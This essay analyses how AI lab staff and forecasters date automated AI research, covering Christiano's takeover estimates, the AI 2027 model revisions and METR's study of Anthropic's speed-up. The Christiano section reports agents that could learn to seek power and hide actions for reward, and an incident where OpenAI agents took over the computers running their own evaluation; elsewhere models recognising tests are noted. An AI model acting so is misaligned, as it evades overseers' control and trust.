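Even if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, that is compatible with Wei's forecast of acceleration without an explosion. Cotra worries that the acceleration could compound, and writes that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. A single estimate of the pace can't distinguish between these futures. If METR repeated its assessment in a year, a pace still about double the old one would support Wei, while a pace that had doubled again would be strong evidence against him.

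## Safety staff, capabilities staff and people who have left

Both early and late forecasts come from more than one part of the labs. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to drive more and more of its own development over the next few years, while Wei, who also did research at OpenAI, expected the change to take about a decade. Yet people often assume that safety staff expect automated AI researchers earlier than capabilities staff do. If they were right, we could roughly guess a person's forecast from their job, and we would learn little from a safety researcher's early date.

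### Whether safety staff give earlier dates

There is little evidence on whether safety and capabilities staff forecast differently. Field and colleagues list all eleven of their current and former lab participants as research scientists, and the published figures from Anthropic's staff poll don't separate the two groups. The belief that they differ probably comes largely from a few well-known people who left OpenAI, such as Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment there.

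Reporters may also make safety researchers seem more alarmed than they are by giving that label to alarmed staff who did other work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, had spent three years on pretraining, which is capabilities work. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* nonetheless counts him among the "safety-focused researchers" who have left the labs.

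Some safety researchers have given late dates. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a 2023 interview, Patel's first *Paul Christiano* episode, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel's summary calls these "relatively modest timelines" but doesn't define the event being forecast.

Older figures about safety staff often concern the level of risk, not when it would arise. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, recalled a guess from 2017, based on private correspondence, that at least 80% of safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and three research institutes saw more than a 10% chance that the field would fail to solve some technical safety problem. Someone could hold that view without expecting the problem to arise until 2060.

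If a good survey found that safety staff gave a median forecast of 2028 and capabilities staff gave 2030, the gap might have existed before anyone was hired, because people who expect automation soon have more reason to choose safety work. A poll of recruits in their first week would show whether it did.

Safety and capabilities staff might also see different evidence, since safety staff look for dangerous abilities and capabilities staff see more of the disappointing training runs. The best test would be whether people's forecasts change when they move between teams. The difference in evidence may be small, though. Coxon, who was not on a safety team, said that models recognising when they were being tested had become a routine part of his work.

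The gap between safety and capabilities staff could also arise because safety staff speak more freely, since talking about danger is part of their job. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, the gap should shrink in an anonymous survey. Anthropic already polls its staff, so it could test much of this by adding questions about role and start date, although it would have to merge small teams to keep the answers anonymous.

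Staff views may depend as much on the employer as on the job. In his resignation thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so this is an impression, but few people have worked at both companies.

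### What departures show

People who have left the labs disagree on dates. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. After leaving OpenAI or Meta, Karpathy, Sutskever and LeCun gave later dates or rejected today's methods.

Coxon doesn't seem to have given a date for automated AI research. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This implies he thinks very powerful systems could exist before 2030, but "could" might mean a 5% chance or a 60% one. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

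The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he spent most of those years at OpenAI. Readers who took it literally would think a long-serving Anthropic employee had watched the company go wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon, a capabilities researcher who had left, was correct about the danger and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reply is arguably better evidence than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger still works there and had more to lose by agreeing.

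Counting public departures is a poor way to estimate what staff believe. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, and 30 of them expect automation by 2028. If half of those 30 speak publicly, but only a tenth of the other 70 do, 15 people with early dates and seven with late ones will have spoken. About two thirds of those who spoke would expect automation by 2028, compared with 30% of everyone who left. These numbers are invented, but someone who expects no dramatic change for 15 years has little reason to announce it when leaving.

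### Paul Christiano's change of mind

Christiano's case is more informative because he published probabilities years apart and explained why they changed. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he still leads. In 2023 he was also a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. He says his forecasts are his own and not the board's.

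In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written the day he joined, Christiano (2026) said that full automation of AI research "could easily take anywhere from several months to several years". OpenAI's date of March 2028, then 18 months away, falls within that range. His other estimates are for different events and conditions.

| When | Event | Condition | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
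| 2023 | AI takeover, no date given | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| 2023 | AI takeover, no date given | No policy effort to prevent it | Perhaps 50% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control | All things considered | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | All things considered | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
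| November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Labs do not slow down | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

He gave the coin-flip estimate in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI risk held in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces the lectures. In them he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans make now. A person who tried to stop them would have about as much chance as one who tried to stop the US military.

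He thinks this could happen within six to 12 months because full automation of AI research might set off an intelligence explosion. If it did, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. Labs also train agents to maximize reward, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done whenever that raises their score. He compares a takeover to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the attack fell short of a takeover mainly because the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

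Two developments changed his view between September and November. The first was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. The second was METR's report on Anthropic, which he took to mean that the pace of progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limits on computing power. In a passage that Zvi (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also says that his most obvious mistake was that things had "moved way faster than I anticipated", and that this was already true a year earlier.

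It is unclear how much his estimate of the risk rose. Headlines put the new estimate at about 10%, up from 4% in September. But 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so he could have described his September estimate in the same words. He also warned in September that his numbers did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is a clearer sign of change, since in 2023 he gave only a 15% chance to a somewhat different event by 2030.

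His evidence is weaker than his alarm suggests. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, so AI's success with them shows little about whether it can choose good research directions. METR studied one company, and Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models. Still, lab staff have reasons to exaggerate, so an outside check that agrees with them makes their claims more credible. Zvi is therefore too harsh when he objects that METR's result was what anyone who listened to lab staff should have expected, and so shouldn't have changed many minds.

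Christiano's view of the near future is also unusual among people who worry about AI. According to Mother Jones, the consensus in the AI safety community is that the danger is a few years away rather than a few months. The magazine also notes that he is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has drawn similar conclusions from the METR report, so their views are probably not independent.

### Whether leaving makes people more reliable

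Leaving a lab removes some incentives, but a former employee may still hold shares. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that researchers who quit over safety in the past typically left after years in the job, once their shares had vested and were theirs to keep. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, but he still holds shares in OpenAI.

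This makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote Anthropic. Kokotajlo also refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, risking millions of dollars in equity, according to Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Agreements not to criticise a former employer also distort the public record, because staff who sign them may keep their criticisms to themselves.

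Some people then build a new career on their forecast. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund around his view of AI, and Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that publishes forecasts. Either would find it awkward to announce that little will happen before 2040. Late forecasts can also benefit the people who make them, since Sutskever and LeCun both run companies that argue to investors that today's methods are not enough.

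Christiano also has an interest in early dates, because the Alignment Research Center works on a backup plan in case today's safety methods fail, and such a plan matters more if superintelligence is near. But he already led the centre in 2023, when he forecast later dates, and an incentive that hasn't changed can't easily explain why someone changed their mind. For the same reason, a former employee's revised forecast is usually more informative than the date they gave on leaving, provided that they explain the revision.

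### The same date with a different danger

On Christiano's numbers, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a one-in-two chance that it then takes over give a takeover risk of about 17%. This fits his remark that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. A colleague who agreed with him about timing but thought that superintelligence would take over only one time in 20 would put the risk for the year at under 2%.

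Christiano's estimate of the danger of careless development barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but his forecast dates moved much earlier. In 2023 he put the chance of AI takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and in 2026 he still called it a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest route.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though they disagreed widely about timelines. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the world needed a plan for it. They also disagreed about how well such AI would treat people and what to infer from how nice today's models mostly seem.

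People who forecast similar dates can also give different advice. Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement and calls for "extreme caution", but Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that he wants labs to keep developing AI, strengthen safeguards and coordinate slowdowns when necessary. Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms now. His main reason is weak security, which he thinks would take at least several months to fix. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he fears that if a lab slowed down later, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He admitted that few people share his view, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

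Lifland wrote in November that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon then complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. A survey of lab staff would therefore need to ask separately when AI will automate research, how likely a takeover is if that happens, and what the respondent means by a takeover.

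## How the AI 2027 authors moved their dates back and then forward

Lifland gave that warning as he moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from about 2030 to 2027. In the nineteen months after *AI 2027* came out, he and his co-authors first pushed their dates back by years and then brought them forward. They date their forecasts and usually explain the changes, so outsiders can check whether a revision came from new evidence about AI, a change to the group's model or a switch to a different milestone.

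### The scenario and its first model

*AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the AI race. Its AI agents take over coding and then AI research. The story then splits into two endings, depending on what people decide. In one of them, AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres.

Any single scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled putting the chance of one central plot detail, the goals the AIs end up with, at perhaps 10% or 20%. The year in the title also became doubtful while the group was writing, because Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. He has since explained that they considered setting the story a year later but decided this would take a lot of work and change none of the implications.

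AI 2027 drew on two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone somewhat stronger than Automated Coder (AC). One extended the trend in METR's time horizons, and the other estimated when AI would max out existing tests and how long the remaining steps would take. They gave medians of 2027 and 2028, respectively. Lifland suspected that the models were missing something, so his own median was 2030.

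In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 forecasting models. The time-horizon model gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user tested this by starting the model at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

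titotal also objected that the group had treated the 10% as certain, although it affected the result more than almost any other number. Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but accepted some of the points. The group withdrew one of its arguments for the accelerating curve, admitted that a graph it had tweeted did not show a typical run of the model, and later allowed for uncertainty in the 10%.

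The group kept the accelerating curve. Its main argument for the curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but not to expect it by 2029. The 10% figure had largely determined that date in advance.

### The revisions in order

The table covers the two authors with the fullest records. Its main sources are AI Futures Project's January 2026 list of past medians and the group's three later updates. That list equates artificial general intelligence with top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), so the table uses TED-AI throughout.

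| Date | Who | Milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2027 | No change since late 2022 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | Mainly an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gaps between test scores and real work |
| April 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | The first models, with an allowance for their flaws |
| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 | Corrections to the models; signs that AI slowed some programmers down |
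| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with the reasoning of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | About 2030 | Events running somewhat behind the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 | Early results from the new AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC; TED-AI | Late 2029; December 2030 | AI Futures Model |
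| January 2026 | Lifland | AC; TED-AI | Early 2032; January 2035 | AI Futures Model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC; TED-AI | Mid-2028; about mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons; an impressive new model |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC; TED-AI | Mid-2030; about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 | Three methods with similar results |
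| August 2026 | Lifland | SAR | About 2030 | The same methods, with an allowance for unknown errors |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | SAR | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The January 2026 list also includes older forecasts. Kokotajlo's answers to a forecasting question in 2018 imply a median of around 2070, but his median was 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. Over this longer period, their forecasts mostly moved earlier, with a brief reversal in 2025.

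### How the AI Futures Model works

The group published the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The model centres on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Raising effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments. This improves the software faster, which raises effective compute again.

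The AI Futures Project's model divides the process into three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon that the forecaster thinks AC requires. It also allows for slower growth in chips, money and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for faster later doublings.

The second stage, from AC to SAR, is short if AI already has good research taste when it takes over coding, and longer if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

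The outcome of the third stage, from SAR to superintelligence, depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each round of improvement takes less time than the last, even without more chips. This happened in 38% of runs with Lifland's settings. In some of the others, progress stalled until the company got more computing power.

Only some of the inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses, so the program picks a value for each uncertain input from a range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times to get a spread of dates. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 Lifland's runs gave a median of late 2030 for AC, which he moved to mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and data might run short. He gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

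METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable inputs in the AI Futures Model and offers a replacement with eight. It also notes that changing a single input, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move AC from 2028 to 2049. titotal had found the same weakness in the first model. Allowing for uncertainty in this input had made the forecast more honest, but its date still depended heavily on a guess.

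### Why the dates moved later in 2025

AI Futures Project attributes the later dates more to its new model than to new evidence. The group had decided that its first models overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Mostly because of this correction, the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the first models had.

New evidence contributed to the revisions. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median to a later date, partly because of signs that AI tools might slow experienced programmers down, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group also replaced the superhuman coder milestone with AC, which is a little easier to reach, so comparing Lifland's 2030 for superhuman coder with his 2032 for AC slightly understates how far he moved.

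Kokotajlo accepted the new model's dates against his instincts. He wrote in December that it felt as if AC could not be more than five years away, but that his intuitions were probably wrong. Lifland wrote that he was glad he had distrusted the first model, since his forecast of a superhuman coder in 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's date of December 2028. Eleven months later, Lifland expected SAR, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. No company has reached either milestone, so nobody can yet say which forecast was better, and Lifland judged the first model too early.

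### Why they moved earlier in 2026

The April 2026 revision came mostly from new data. METR had published an improved version of its time-horizon test and results for three new models, and both authors shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly a third of it because he lowered the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to lab researchers who kept predicting earlier dates than theirs.

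In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of estimating when AC would arrive. One used the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. This method extrapolates only the part of the uplift above 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

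Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift at AC at 20, and estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC around May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring AC forward to about November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower.

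All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo found striking and which made him slightly more confident. In a footnote, AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple version of the uplift calculation before he chose his own inputs. The methods share much of the same underlying model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, and it did little to guard against a surprise within the next three months.

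In the August update, all members also assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some had been forecasting what would actually happen and others what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The new assumption alone can make a forecast earlier, so small differences between the April and August dates mean little.

### How the scenario compared with events

The group also checks its dates by comparing quantities in *AI 2027*, such as AI companies' revenue and computing power, with the real ones to estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario. In April 2026 it estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August its estimate was 70% to 90%, but by then it had dropped some old predictions and changed how it measured others, so the increase may partly reflect the changes in method.

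If real progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This assumes that the real world goes through the same steps in the same order, only more slowly.

In the scenario's section on mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the group wrote in August that this did not seem to have happened. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the scenario's OpenBrain. It was more satisfied with the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", and with the prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind, since the real gap was about seven.

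The group said its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey it uses to measure this showed no progress, although the group thinks AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. The scenario had also overestimated how much AI would speed up software research. In an earlier grading, the group put this speed-up at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and one critic argued that the overall result mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The August update accepted that the research speed-up, the measure most relevant to whether AI can accelerate its own development, was behind the scenario's prediction.

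Naam makes a similar objection with different data. He compares the scenario's curve for the length of task AI can do with OpenAI's records of its own staff's work. In those records, task length at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario had predicted. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the records may not show the limit of what AI can do, but they are a better test than benchmark scores of whether AI can do researchers' jobs.

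### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggested that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than the scenario had predicted. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the rise in the pace of progress to 1.9 times its earlier level. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

When the group ran its model to match the scenario, AI reached this level of speed-up around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The estimate for November 2026 was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

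Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate a new date for SAR.

| Method | How it works | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Extend recent progress at a constant pace until AI's taste matches the best human's | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | Extend the rising gain in research productivity from each added point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
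| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assume that better software alone can set off an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | Extend the trend in Anthropic's ratings of its own work | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per capability point, one date assumes that Anthropic's staff reports are accurate, and the other assumes, at the opposite extreme, that AI had given no meaningful help until a year earlier. Capability points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Only the filtered model calculates how further automation would speed up progress. Most of the other methods leave this out, so their dates are later than the group thinks likely.

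The filtered model gives the most surprising date, three months after the update. To get it, the group ran the AI Futures Model with the same inputs as before and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. When the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the runs it had first kept.

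Filtering can correct for a model's wrong inputs but not for a wrong structure, and either could explain an outcome that the model gave less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that the post might contain modelling errors because they had hurried to publish it. February 2027 is best read as what their model implies if its structure and METR's figures are both right, and "some time in 2027" as what the group believes.

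Several of the methods also rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates at once. As 凤凰网 notes, outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published graph, but the 80%, and therefore the 1.7, depends largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the 80% figure. He endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but has since changed his mind. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but it did not rule out growth in the computing power Anthropic spends on experiments. Tadepalli thinks experiment computing power has almost certainly grown faster than before, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it as they become more productive. By his reading of Greenblatt's model, experiment computing power at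 twice its usual trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. That would leave a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else, and the group's August forecasts would look less wrong.

He also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the group also forecast a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. A company could have AI that is better than every human AI researcher and still lack the data to make it better than the best lawyers or engineers. METR's report gave people who expect a long gap between these milestones no new information about that gap. This is a strong objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it doesn't affect the SAR forecast.

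His evidence from Google is more mixed. Google DeepMind's newest models caught up with its competitors' in late 2026, although many observers, including Tadepalli, had assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. If AI help were already the main source of progress, a lab with weaker internal models should have found it harder to catch up. But he concedes that Google may still be behind in its unreleased models.

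### Why medians drift without new evidence

A forecaster's median date can move later every year even if the forecaster learns only that the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks an automated AI researcher could arrive at any time, with a constant hazard rate of 25% a year. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. At this rate, the chance is about 2% over the next month and about 22% over the next year. The yearly chance is below 25% because each month's chance applies only if the event hasn't happened in an earlier month.

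The chance that the event hasn't happened after *t* years is e^(−0.25*t*). This falls to one half when *t* = ln 2 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.8 years. Since the rate never changes, the median is always 2.8 years away, so the forecaster has to move the median date back a year for every year that passes without the event.

| Forecast made on 1 January, with no arrival so far | Median date | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
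|---|---|---|
| 2027 | October 2029 | 63% |
| 2028 | October 2030 | 53% |
| 2029 | October 2031 | 39% |
| 2030 | October 2032 | 22% |

The forecaster's view of the technology never changed, but a newspaper could report this as three delays in three years. The last column is a fairer test of whether a forecaster's view has changed, because it tracks the probability of one event by a fixed deadline. A consistent forecaster should not expect that probability to move in a particular direction. It is 63% at the start of 2027. There is a 22% chance that the event happens during the year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 78% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 53%. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is also 63%.

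The original forecast therefore implied a fall from 63% to 53% after an uneventful year. A fall to 35% would mean the forecaster had become more doubtful about the technology. If the figure rose while the event still hadn't happened, something must have persuaded them that it was closer than they had thought.

Drift explains only part of the revisions to the *AI 2027* forecasts. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the date came about two years closer. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median moved about two and a half years later. By the reasoning in the example above, nine uneventful months would explain about nine months of that shift. Most of the rest came from the new model and from doubts about the pace of progress.

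The test also shows that the November revision was a real change of mind. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. A straight line between these points gives roughly 14% by the end of 2027. In November 2026 he thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. SAR requires AI that does all of a company's coding, so his probability of AC by the end of 2027 had risen from about 14% to more than 50%, even though a year passing without AC would by itself have lowered it. The new forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, but that can't explain a change this large unless he had earlier thought a slowdown very likely.

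In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he raised the chance of it arriving before 2028 to more than 50%.

The authors could make this test easier for others by publishing a yearly list of each author's probabilities for, say, AC by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2030. They publish their current distributions in full, but their charts of past forecasts mostly show medians. After the April update, a reader asked for a graph showing how the whole distribution had changed.

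### How the press reported the changes

In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other outlets repeated the story. The Croatian outlet tportal ran it as *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"), and the Romanian outlet Antena 3 as *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Both articles gave the new forecast as autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

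Both articles were more careful than their headlines and mentioned that 2027 had only been the most likely year. Readers would still have concluded that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2034, but his median for TED-AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

According to AI Futures Project, several newspapers mistook the default figures on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, but those figures used Lifland's inputs. The group wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained an error. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or new modes. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

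In November, the Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) made the opposite mistake, reporting that the project had "pulled forward its own grim timeline by five months". Five months was how far reality was ahead of the scenario, according to METR's estimate. Lifland's median for SAR had moved by about three years, and Kokotajlo's by at least a year. 凤凰网's article explained the figure correctly, but the summary on the page made the same mistake.

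In April, seven months before METR's report, the authors started moving their dates earlier, and in August they moved them slightly earlier again. Those updates were less dramatic, and the January and November stories together make the reversal look sudden.

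## How far staff can judge the speed-up from inside

People at the frontier labs often say they expect automated AI researchers soon because they can feel AI speeding up their own work. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which was studying Anthropic at the time, estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

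These figures measure different things, so both could be right. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. The polls are also weak evidence of how fast people work, and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error.

### How METR studied Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic models for free, mostly to analyse data.

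METR had broad access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, lists test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, headcounts, computing power, spending on agents, code output and each team's own estimates of how much AI helped. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases.

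METR worked most closely with two employees who, it believed, knew more than anyone else about measuring the speed-up. They collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. This probably made the assessment much better informed, but it also means that METR's view of the company came partly from two people who work there.

METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If scores rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 a year after it, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. On these tests, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio.

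The result depends on METR's method of calculation. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was. In the example above, an earlier pace of 13.5 points a year instead of 10 would cut the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its competitors do, so comparing them may be misleading.

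METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning those a computer can grade. METR had doubted that such an acceleration was likely, because each advance in AI tends to need more effort than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the estimate of about two, but disagreements remained.

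The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is harder to estimate. METR's figure of about 80% is a guess about October 2026, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. An employee who noticed at the time that work was moving faster may therefore have been wrong about why.

METR's estimate could also be too low. It may give too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further, and AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved at real work.

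### Why METR gave the polls little weight

Staff answered the polls in Slack. Their average answer of about 12 was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

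METR had already criticised a more formal survey of how Anthropic staff used the company's models, which Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 partly relied on. In its May review, METR (2026) said the results showed little about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

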